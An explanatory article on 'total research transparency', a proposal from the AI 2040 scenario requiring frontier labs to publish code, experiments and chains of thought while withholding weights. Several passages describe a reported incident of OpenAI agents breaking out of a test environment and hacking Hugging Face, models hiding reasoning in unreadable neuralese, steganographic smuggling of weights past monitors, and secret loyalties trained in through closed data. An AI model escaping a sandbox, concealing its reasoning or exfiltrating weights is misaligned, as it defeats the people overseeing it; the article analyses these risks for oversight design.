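# Total research transparency as a rule for frontier AI labs

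## What frontier labs know and who can see it

Total research transparency is a proposed rule for the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. It would require them to show the public nearly all of their research as it happens, including their code, training methods, experiments and training runs. The finished models and some of the data would stay private. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed the rule in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together. No government or company appears to have adopted the rule.

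Developers at this level are called frontier labs. American policy writers usually mean Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI by the term, but a government project that trained equally capable models would also count.

### What a lab produces

Each lab's chatbot runs on a model, which consists of weights, the many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers. The lab's software feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little, using thousands of chips. In later stages, called reinforcement learning, the software gives the model tasks and rewards successful attempts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's permission and can alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some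 developers publish their weights, a practice known as open weights, and they can do so without releasing the code and data that produced them.

To build a model, a lab writes training code and collects or creates training data, including practice tasks that software can grade automatically. It also produces experimental results: curves of how fast a model improved, tests of half-trained models and records of ideas that did not work. These experiments lead to algorithmic discoveries, which are new ways to get more capability from the same computing power, such as a better architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), training method or data recipe. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists better data, improved training algorithms, more reinforcement learning and bigger models among the drivers of AI progress. A lab can make a model bigger mostly by buying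 chips, but it needs knowledge to improve its data and algorithms.

Weights are too large to memorise or copy quickly, so a lab can guard them by limiting who can reach the machines and how much data can leave the building. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, describes data centers with outgoing connections so narrow that copying the weights out would take decades. Such connections would not stop an engineer from taking a discovery to a new employer, because a discovery may fit in a few pages. Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, in a short conference paper in 2017, and a competent engineer who has read it can rebuild the design from memory.

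People also can't take back a discovery. A stolen model becomes outdated as better ones appear, but once people understand a training method, that knowledge remains and later methods build on it. The 2040 scenario gives this as a main reason for wanting fewer discoveries.

This contrast needs qualifying. Someone who learns a training method still needs chips, data and a lot of money to produce a model, whereas stolen weights work at once. Much of what labs know is also too extensive for anyone to memorize. The scenario distinguishes new architectures and optimization methods, which are easy to pass on, from huge libraries of practice tasks, software designed together with particular chips, and techniques that help only at very large scale. It is uncertain how much of a lab's lead consists of knowledge that is easy to pass on, and outsiders are badly placed to tell.

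### Who sees it today

Employees see the most, but not all of them see everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, expects labs to restrict information internally until only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what the newest system can do. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, he guessed that labs typically announced a frontier capability to the public three to nine months after it first existed. That guess is now a year and a half old.

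A few outside evaluators can see part of what frontier labs know. The best documented case is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It is useful to evaluators because a model that is about to cheat on a test may write the plan down in plain English. Evaluators worry about neuralese, which is reasoning that a model carries in internal numbers people cannot read. METR asked the four companies whether any of their models had an architecture that allowed neuralese, and all four said no.

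METR had more freedom in using the models than in questioning the companies. A staff member who ran the exercise describes it in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, which ruled out open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material. In METR's first exercise with a tester embedded at a company, that group was one person, who spent three weeks hiding what he knew in meetings with his own manager. A friend of the staff member compared the questionnaire to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the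 blueprints.

METR says the companies removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. If that is right, readers lost less information to the redactions than to the limits on what METR could ask. The terms also vary between reviews. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR a draft of its internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the risk report.

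The public learns about incidents in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a 3 August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI was releasing the details a little at a time. METR published its own brief investigation on 26 August.

It is less clear what governments can see. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court knows how the labs train their models. He and his co-authors also hold that the US executive branch could look into the data centers whenever it chose, because the Defense Production Act gives the president sweeping powers over industry. One reader objected that using such powers uses up a lot of a president's political capital and that the government might lose in court. Even officials who did look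 would currently depend largely on the lab's employees to explain what was there, and those employees have an interest in the answer.

Users see the least of the research, but they can observe much of a released model's behaviour by questioning it as much as they like. The scenario calls this direct access perhaps the most important form of transparency. Users can also read some official documents, though they have no way to check whether the training matched them. By the time of the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Anthropic had published the "constitution" it uses in training and the standing instructions it gives its chatbot Claude, and OpenAI had published a "model spec" describing how ChatGPT should ideally behave.

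### Where the proposal came from

Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 article with Dean Ball, a policy analyst. It appeared on 16 October, a few weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill the two men disagreed about. They agreed that labs now rarely published their frontier research, and that the public could not deliberate about a technology it could not see. They proposed four measures, which a legislature could impose or companies could promise to follow. Under one, a lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, perhaps through a government institute that would not name the lab. Under another, it would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.

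A lab would also publish its safety cases, with redactions where needed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's scheme, no regulator would have to approve it, but outside scientists could look for flaws. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection. A lab would disclose that it had reached a capability but could keep its methods secret.

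In the April 2025 essay, Kokotajlo went further and explained that he had changed his mind. He had once thought openness would intensify a race that the most reckless competitor would win. He now believed that the rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what American labs were doing whether or not the American public did. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He argued that such secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the most powerful AI systems were trustworthy. It would also leave the decisions to a similarly small group of executives and officials, who would hold unprecedented power even if the systems turned out to be trustworthy.

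So Kokotajlo proposed that labs let far more people see their work. Once its models passed some threshold, a lab would keep a public scoreboard of its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in use inside the company. It would also publish an up-to-date safety case, which its employees could criticise without prior approval. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety cases and the models. He did not derive that figure, and he said he was less confident in the particular policies than in the general argument. He did not ask labs to publish their code, and he presented his position as a compromise between the secrecy he expected by default and the full release of weights and code.

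Plan A, the central recommendation of *AI 2040*, would open to everyone the methods that Ball and Kokotajlo had been willing to let labs keep private in 2024. Six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, published it on 9 July 2026. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo summarised the plan as requiring companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", though it also withholds a significant part of the training data.

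Plan A is a year-by-year scenario from the present to 2040, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China strike a deal because neither will slow down while the other races. They trace the world's AI chips and gather them in data centers that both sides can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors think the two countries could find 98.5 percent of the chips. Companies keep training models in these data centers, under a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise in step. Most of the improvement comes from more computing power and comparatively little from new algorithms, because algorithms spread and nobody can recall them, whereas the two sides could destroy the new data centers if the deal collapsed. In the mid-2030s development pauses at models about as good as the top human experts, and people use those models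 to work out how to make anything stronger safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a long interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo named total research transparency as one of Plan A's four principles, along with buying time, spreading AI widely and keeping the progress reversible. He told Lawfare that it was "in some sense, the foundation of the deal". Yet when a reader doubted online that companies and states would accept it, the plan's authors replied that Plan A does not depend on total research transparency and is quite consistent with laxer arrangements. They still think it is the best option, and a viable one if enough people push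 for it.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if one considers who needs to see what. The US and Chinese governments do not trust each other, so each needs to see how the other uses its computing power. Auditors inside the data centers could provide that information without the public seeing any code, and the authors describe regimes that would work this way. A deal between the two governments therefore doesn't require public access, which has to be justified by other benefits. The authors mainly hope that governments and companies would make better decisions about AI if outsiders could check the evidence, and secondarily that both would find it harder to abuse their power. The drawback is that everyone would get the discoveries, including any covert project (a secret AI effort that breaks the agreement).

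## What would be published, what would be withheld, and how

A METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence summarizes total research transparency as a rule that, to a first approximation, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run whatever experiment an AI researcher can run. The plan would withhold only the weights, part of the training data, and a small amount of other sensitive information.

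Giving the public equal access to whatever researchers see also has a drawback, because a lab can then keep something from the public only by keeping it from its own researchers too. Under the plan, therefore, nobody inside or outside the company could look directly at the weights.

### What is open and what is closed

| Item | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Code and documentation | The programs that train and test models, and the notes that explain them | Open |
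| Experiments and training runs | What researchers tried and what came of it | Open |
| Loss curves | Graphs of how wrong a model's predictions are as training goes on | Open, even during the run |
| Prompts and chains of thought | The instructions that models receive inside the research sites, and the reasoning text they write there | Open |
| Weights | The numbers a trained model consists of | Closed |
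| Activations | The intermediate numbers a model calculates while it works on an input | Closed |
| Training data | Text, images, practice tasks and other material a model learns from | Closed in significant part |
| Hyperparameters | Settings of a training run, such as how far each adjustment moves the weights | Some closed |
| Customer data | What users send to a model and what it answers | Closed |

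The authors want to keep the weights secret because a leak would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier, though they don't think either would necessarily be fatal. They probably want to withhold activations too because activations can reveal the weights. Someone with enough examples of the numbers that enter and leave a layer of a model can calculate that layer's weights. The size of the training data may be part of the reason for withholding it, along with the personal and copyrighted material that large collections of text contain.

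The exception for hidden hyperparameters is odder, because an engineer who chooses a setting knows what it is. A setting can be secret from every human only if software picks it and doesn't report it. The exception would therefore suit a future in which AI systems tune most training runs, but it fits present practice badly.

Loss curves raise a different difficulty because anyone may look at them, but software calculates them from weights and data that nobody may see. The same goes for many results in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's internal calculations. For example, a chart of which activations rise when a model lies summarizes closed material. A summary can be so detailed that it amounts to a copy, and the definition doesn't specify when that happens. The proposal relies instead on limiting how much information of any kind can leave the site.

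### Where the records of an experiment go

Plan A sorts data centers into two kinds. Research data centers allow the training runs and experiments a company needs to produce new weights. Inference means running a trained model, and inference data centers can run only finished models from an approved list. Users can send any request to an inference data center, but an answer can leave only after the monitors verify that an approved model produced it.

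Companies would still own and operate their machines. A research data center would be a campus where several companies have buildings. The American and Chinese governments would station auditors there and install monitoring devices so that each company's machines record what they do.

Those records go to three databases. The opaque internal database holds the closed items, and no person can view its contents directly. The transparent internal database holds everything else, but only researchers physically on the campus can read it directly. The transparent public database is open to everyone on the internet and records whatever goes into or out of the campus, including what researchers do remotely on the machines and what members of the public ask to see.

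Suppose an engineer at one of the companies thinks of a training method that needs fewer examples. She works in another city and sends her code to the campus to be tested. Because the public database records incoming material, her code becomes public as soon as she sends it, before the test has produced any result. A competitor could start the same test that afternoon.

The campus machines then train a small model with her method. The weights and activations go into the opaque database. The code, the non-secret settings and the loss curve go into the transparent internal one, where a colleague on the campus can look at the curve during the run. The engineer herself has to request the curve, and her company has to buy capacity on the campus's outgoing connection to send it. The proposal would limit that connection to about 1 megabyte a second and sell the capacity in a continuous auction.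 Whatever the winning bidder sends out also goes to the public database, which anyone can read for free.

Her competitor may want to know whether the method still works on a bigger model. He can buy computing time on the campus and try it on a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. He can run the checkpoint and see how it performs, but he never receives its weights. A university group could do the same, and could also watch the loss curves of a company's largest training run or run fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. People who don't want to write their own analysis could pay to have an AI model on the campus search the internal database and report on some line of research.

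If a finished model uses the method and the governments approve the model, the company sends the weights to an inference data center. This transfer would take far too long at 1 megabyte a second, so it needs a separate high-capacity channel that the limit on outgoing information doesn't cover.

The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a larger version of such a case. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and start arguing in public about whether continual learning is safe, since existing safety cases depend on testers being able to examine a model before its release and on the model not learning much afterwards. In this example the public sees preliminary results, whereas under Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 measures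 it would have heard only once the capability existed.

Under the proposal, outsiders are meant to have the same level of access as company researchers. The right to buy computing time gives them the same kind of access, but not the same amount. A company that can pay for a hundred thousand chips will learn things that a university with a hundred cannot. Engineers on the campus also have an advantage over everyone else, including their own colleagues in other cities, because they can read the internal database without bidding for bandwidth. The public database logs requests, so a scientist who suspects a company of breaking the rules would show that company which records she is looking at.

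The auction also gives companies some reason to wait for a rival to pay, because a winning bidder chooses what is sent out next but gets no exclusive use of it. Records that interest a rich buyer would come out first. A company could buy most of the capacity and fill it with harmless files to delay an embarrassing record. The public copy would expose this, but wouldn't bring the record out any sooner. Reserving part of the connection for auditors and poorer bidders would help, though somebody would then have to decide who qualifies.

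### What the monitoring devices can record

The databases are only as good as their records, some of which would come from network taps, devices that copy the signals passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design with taps on every wire that carries information between a group of AI machines and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short string that works as a fingerprint because any change to the data would almost certainly produce a different string. An auditor can later pick a stretch of traffic, demand the original data and check it against the hash, so the operator can't substitute a cleaned-up version.

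In that design, the auditor does the check in a facility that keeps the data confidential. This matters if the two sides want to verify an agreement while hiding their research from each other. Under total research transparency they would have much less to hide, so the fingerprints would mainly prove that the published record is genuine.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of taps at the boundary at less than 0.01 percent of the data center's upfront cost. Taps on the cables between machines inside the building would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and would probably have to sample traffic at random because there is so much of it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives a broadly similar range for the whole verification system, with a few billion dollars for the first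 hardware and perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent added to the price of each new data center. None of this equipment is ready to install. Astral Codex Ten's author, who has recommended grants to groups working on it, thinks getting it ready would take one or two years.

The public database records what crosses the boundary, and taps there could plausibly capture all of it. The transparent internal database is supposed to record what happens inside, where complete capture looks impractical, so companies' own software would presumably write most of those logs and the monitors would check samples. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes checks of this sort. The operator first commits to a set of records, and the verifier then draws random samples and examines them on machines with no outside connection. The system is meant to distinguish training from inference and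 to confirm that a site runs only approved models.

Random samples are good at detecting activity that uses a lot of computing power. A secret training run that used a tenth of a campus for a month would show up in many samples. But sampling would not reveal a missing page of lab notes or a misleading comment in the code.

### Research, dangerous work and ordinary use

Most AI use isn't AI research, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that conversations with ChatGPT should stay private. The authors divide inference into three risk tiers to determine what needs to be recorded.

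AI systems that do AI research fall in the extreme-risk tier. They need direct access to research computing power, so they would run on the research campus, on machines that the monitors have verified do only inference. They would operate under control protocols, which are safeguards that should hold even if the AI is working against its operators. Total research transparency mostly concerns this tier, because their prompts and chains of thought go into the transparent internal database.

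High-risk work means building things such as robots, AI chips or chipmaking machines, or doing research in dangerous fields, for instance on questions relevant to engineered pandemics. AIs that do this work would run in inference data centers, which would have to keep step-by-step records, called trajectories, of what the AIs did in each task.

Everything else is lower risk, including most chatbots and most legal, medical and office work. For these uses, providers could offer zero data retention, a promise not to store what users send. Only a few models behind the frontier would qualify for the full promise. The AI Futures Project would cap full zero retention at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). It would allow 100 million for a "probabilistic" version, in which providers presumably store a random share of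 conversations, and 100 billion with no such promise. If the world used all of that capacity, about one chip in a million would run under the full promise. When a critic raised this, one of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share.

Some customer records would still end up on the research campuses. Guards would carry the high-risk trajectories there, along with some of the ordinary ones that providers had stored, so that safety researchers could study them. None of the three databases obviously suits this material. Anyone could request it from the transparent internal database, and the safety researchers couldn't read it in the opaque one. The METR staff member in Planned Obsolescence understands the plan as protecting customer data from researchers as well as from the public. If so, the researchers would have to use software that reads the conversations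 and returns only general findings. If they need to read the conversations themselves, the plan has to create a class of records that only some people may see, which would be an exception to the rule of equal access.

### What 1 megabyte a second lets through

One megabyte a second is slower than an ordinary home broadband connection. At that rate, 86.4 gigabytes can leave in a day. The table applies this limit to assumed, round sizes.

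| What leaves | Assumed size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| A 10,000-word account of a discovery | 60 kilobytes | 0.06 seconds |
| A company's training code | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes |
| The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at 4 bytes each | 60 terabytes | 1.9 years |

A parameter is a single weight, and a token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Because the limit depends on the size of the information, the public would probably learn almost every algorithm immediately, while the weights would be withheld.

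But 11.6 days is not long. Engineers often store weights at half a byte each to run a model more cheaply, which would cut the time to six days. A model ten times as large would take almost four months at one byte per weight. If the limit were the only protection, a thief with full use of the connection could take either model well before anyone had built its replacement.

Astral Codex Ten's claim that copying the weights out would take decades needs a further assumption. Twenty years at 1 megabyte a second comes to about 630 terabytes, far more than the trillion-parameter model in the table. The claim makes more sense if a thief has to hide the weights. He would need to win the auction, and if he sent the weights openly, anyone could see a long stream of unexplained numbers in the public copy. So he would have to hide them inside ordinary-looking logs or reports, a technique called steganography.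 If he could use only one byte in every 630 without anybody noticing, the theft would take twenty years. Nobody knows the real fraction. It depends on how well the people and programs that read the public database can spot hidden messages, possibly ones written by a very capable AI.

The thief could also carry the weights out by hand, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Guards would therefore search people for storage devices on the way in and out, as Astral Codex Ten describes. The company also regularly sends weights over the high-capacity channel to the inference data centers, where someone could try to intercept them or smuggle them out among the answers to users. The limit on outgoing data doesn't work without inspectors, because its purpose is to give them time to notice a leak.

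The same limit hinders publishing the research. Anthropic gave a figure of 30,000 AI agents for one of its platforms in September 2026. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token, together they would produce 6 megabytes of text a second, six times the limit. The speed is an assumption and may be too high, since agents spend a lot of time waiting for other programs to finish. Ordinary compression also shrinks text several times over. With both corrections, this platform's output might just fit within the limit. But several companies would share a campus, their logs contain more than agents' writing, and by the 2030s each company would probably run many more agents.

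The description of the regime gives a single limit for outgoing information and leaves open whether it applies to each company, each campus or all the campuses together. If each campus has its own limit and ten campuses hold copies of the same model, accomplices could take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in 28 hours. If one limit covers all ten, the weights are safer, but all the world's frontier research has to share 86.4 gigabytes a day.

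These numbers limit how "total" and "immediate" the transparency could be. People could ask for almost any record, but not every record could reach the internet, because the agents alone would write more than the connection can carry. A record would become public immediately only if it was small and somebody had already asked for it and paid to send it. The rest would stay on the campus until someone looked for them.

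Readers could get around much of the shortage by having an AI read the logs on the campus. It might go through a terabyte and send out ten pages, which would take less than a tenth of a second to send. The reader then has to trust the AI's selection. She can request the passages it relied on, or have another company's model repeat the search, but she can't easily find out what both models left out.

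### Cases the definition leaves open

The rule covers research at frontier projects, while the equipment records what happens on research campuses and at their boundaries. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought research would be very hard to define, especially if every company tried to stay just outside the definition. He expected companies to invest less in research, or to pick research that is useless without their private data or special hardware. One of the authors replied that less investment in algorithms would be welcome, which addresses the drop in investment but not the problem of defining research.

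The databases record what people do with the machines, so an idea that two engineers only discuss over lunch would stay private. It would usually remain secret until the first serious experiment, because they have to use a campus to test it on a large model, and their code becomes available then. The engineers may still keep to themselves why the method works and which of its details matter, since the code doesn't have to include an explanation. Managers' discussions about what to try next would also stay private if they happen in a company's offices and not on the campus machines.

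This exception would shrink as AI agents do more of the research, because agents that reason in text write down nearly everything they consider. It would grow again if the agents reasoned in neuralese, because that reasoning happens in activations, which the definition puts in the opaque database. A company could therefore switch to such agents and remove much of its research reasoning from public view without breaking any publication rule. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict neuralese separately or make an exception for activations that contain reasoning.

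Failed experiments are simpler to handle. If a test runs on a campus, its code and results go into the transparent internal database whether or not the idea worked, so researchers don't have to decide that a failure is worth writing up. But nobody may ask for those results, because people request what they have heard of and pay for what they expect to be useful. A list of every experiment, with a line on how each one ended, would take up very little bandwidth and make requests much easier. The proposed public database would contain the code that people sent in from outside, but not necessarily the outcomes.

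An independent researcher who works on a small computer and has no connection with a frontier project is outside the definition and can keep her discoveries to herself. The rule does cover a frontier company's employee working on a small computer at home or in an office, because it applies to the project's research wherever it happens. Kokotajlo has said that the ideas themselves must be "totally transparent to the public", a phrase that a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post quoted back to him. But no monitoring device is attached to the employee's laptop, so the company would have to report her work voluntarily, or the governments would have to inspect offices as well as data centers. The proposed system of databases and taps doesn't include office inspections.

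How much escapes this way depends on how much research can be done on small computers. Another commenter on the same post guessed, without explaining the figure, that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that their owners could declare. If both figures are about right, most important discoveries would have to be tested in one of these data centers before anyone could be sure of them. But Astral Codex Ten warns that as chips and algorithms keep improving, a model that takes a city-sized data center today may one day need only the hardware of a university department.

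Some of the material covered by the general rule would be dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it for that help and read the answers. Under the rule, these prompts and chains of thought would go into the transparent database, and a member of the public could request the most alarming transcript. The exception for a small amount of other sensitive information presumably covers such transcripts, but it is worded so loosely that it could also cover results that are merely embarrassing. Much therefore depends on who decides what the exception covers.

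The largest gap is in the training data. Data recipes count as algorithmic discoveries, but under the definition some would be published and others could be withheld. If a company finds a way for one model to write practice tasks for another, the program that produces the tasks is code, so it would be published and a competitor could run it. If the company instead pays thousands of doctors and engineers to write the tasks, the result is a dataset, which the company may be able to keep in the opaque database, where nobody else can use it.

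A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. In the scenario, academics come to feel that the model has also become subtly smarter, though standard tests don't show it, and they complain that the paper is too general for anyone to reconstruct what the company did. Under total research transparency, they could also see the code and the loss curves, and might be able to buy computing time to train two small models, one with the dataset and one without it. Comparing the models would show them that the dataset made the difference, but not what was in it.

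This also weakens the authors' claim that a company could no longer train a secret loyalty into its models. They write that monitors would track and publish every step of training, but a developer could implant such a loyalty through examples in the training data, and some of that data would be closed. The definition bars people from viewing the opaque database directly, but it does not rule out using software to search for suspicious examples and report what it finds. It is uncertain whether this would catch a well-hidden loyalty. The public would at least know that a closed dataset went into the model and could ask why it was closed.

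The authors guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak out under total research transparency, depending on how much of it comes from things like new architectures and how much from large improvements to datasets. They call the estimate very rough, say they are not security experts, and would like people who are to make their own. If they are right, about a third of algorithmic progress would stay secret, and a company could keep more of its own progress secret by shifting effort from methods to data.

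## How the regime differs from ordinary publication

Even with these gaps, the regime would make public far more than scientists usually publish, and much sooner. In ordinary science, researchers decide which results to write up and when. They send the paper to a journal or, more often in AI, to a conference for peer review, in which other specialists read it and recommend whether to accept it. Whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, which improves their chances of getting jobs and grants. Researchers therefore have reason to publish, but also to say nothing until they have finished. David Haussler, a genome scientist, recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that successful biomedical researchers before the 1990s held on to their data for as long as they could.

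AI conferences have encouraged authors to share more. As *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) notes, the large AAAI conference has a checklist on which authors state whether they will release their code when the paper comes out. They may answer no. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers eleven years of papers from five leading AI conferences, found no evidence that such checklists sped up the trend towards better documentation.

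### What would change

The proposal would require companies to publish their research. They could no longer keep a method secret, or wait until their own product was on sale before describing it. Readers would have less help judging what is worth reading. An author who bothers to write a paper presumably thinks the result is worth reading, but most of what the regime made public would not have been chosen this way, and no reviewer would have looked at it.

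Readers would also see the work while it is still under way. By the time a paper appears, the researchers know how the work turned out and can shape their account to fit the result. Someone who follows an experiment while it runs sees what the researchers see, including ideas that look promising for a week and then fail.

Papers also report only some of a team's results. A team may write that its method halves the cost of training and leave out the settings in which it made no difference. Journals and conferences rarely publish failed experiments, so other teams waste time repeating them. Even a candid report can leave out most of the work. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training of its V3 model at about $5.6 million and said that this excluded its earlier research and experiments. Under the proposed rule, outsiders could have looked up those experiments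 and estimated their cost.

The duty to publish code matters most where a written description is vague. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* points out that if a paper describes a method well enough for others to reproduce it, releasing the code reveals no further secrets. It only saves other people work, though the original researchers may lose their head start on the next paper as a result. But a company that deliberately leaves details out of its report would reveal a lot by releasing the code.

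The proposal also includes a right to run experiments. Hardly anyone can check a published claim about training at the largest scale, because they would need the chips. In ordinary publication, a peer reviewer who doubts such a claim can ask the authors for another test and wait. Under the proposal, she could pay to run the test herself.

The effect on credit is less clear. The public database would show who submitted a piece of code first, which is better evidence than scientists usually have in a dispute over priority. But a rival with more chips could still finish the work sooner and write the paper that others cite.

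### One discovery by four routes

Suppose four researchers find a training method that halves the cost of reaching a given level of capability. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training could save $500 million with it, or get what would otherwise have cost $2 billion. The table shows who would know about the method if the researchers sent it to a journal, posted it as a preprint (a paper put online without waiting for peer review), kept it secret inside a company, or worked under total research transparency. The example assumes that the paper takes three weeks to write and that the journal takes about nine months to publish it.

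| Route | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | The four researchers | The researchers, an editor and a few reviewers | Anyone who reads the paper, with the code if the authors chose to release it |
| Preprint | The four researchers | Anyone who reads it; other teams have started testing it on small models | Most of the field, but the labs' own large tests are private |
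| Company secret | The team and its managers | Employees who need it for their work | Those employees, companies that have hired some of them, and perhaps a rival that found it independently |
| Total research transparency | Anyone who looks at the code; the first results go out if somebody requests them | Anyone, along with the results of rivals' larger tests | Anyone, along with the variants that failed |

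The entry for the regime's first day is a bit misleading. The code might be one of thousands of files released that day, and the researchers may not yet know whether the method works. A competitor that uses software to scan every new file would probably notice it before any academic did, and a covert project might too.

After a year, everyone knows the method, whether it was published in a preprint or disclosed under the regime. With a preprint, though, the public doesn't know whether the method works on the largest models or which labs use it. The labs would have tested it themselves and kept the results private.

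The rule's effect depends heavily on how much the labs already publish. The regime makes results public a few weeks earlier if researchers would have posted a preprint anyway, but could make them public a year or more earlier if a company would have kept quiet.

### What labs publish now

Frontier AI labs used to publish more. People usually date the change to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training method and data make-up, citing competition and safety. That October, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researcher Rishi Bommasani warned that AI companies were becoming less transparent.

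The index that he and his colleagues introduced scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, from the sources of its training data to its effects on the economy. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that it fell back to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle and averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

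Some of that fall may come from changes to the test, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places to the bottom two.

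The index is also only a rough guide to how much research a company publishes. Companies earn points for disclosures such as how long they keep users' data, so a lab could score well while keeping its best training methods secret. A lab that fully complied with total research transparency might also lose points, because the rule would let it withhold much of its training data.

Another way to measure openness is to count papers. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint by Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis, covers 317 AI companies that had reached a value of over $1 billion and counts only papers on which a company had a leading role. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies had never published one. Of the roughly 919,000 AI papers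 that appeared worldwide in 2025, these companies led 950, or about 0.1 percent. OpenAI's papers attracted 39 percent of the citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers.

These figures probably make the companies look more secretive than they are. Many of the 317 sell products built on AI and may do little research of interest to others. The study covers start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Meta. It also counts journal articles, conference papers and preprints, whereas many AI companies now announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data, according to *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026).

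Grasso also reports a commercial reason for AI companies to withhold research. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company gains little by revealing a technical advance. Google, for example, patented parts of the transformer, yet the whole industry uses it for free.

Chinese companies publish more steadily than American ones, according to Grasso. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason, including two approaches that had not worked. It did not release the training data or the full training code. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all released the weights of leading models, but Wan and colleagues class them as relatively opaque, with an average score of 30. DeepSeek comes closer to the proposed regime than most labs, but it still chose what to explain and published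 only after the model was finished.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and no method

A lab can publish many results without revealing how it produced them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model that it has not released. OpenAI says they solve hundreds of open problems. It put the manuscripts in a public repository under an open-source licence, and for many of the proofs it added a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

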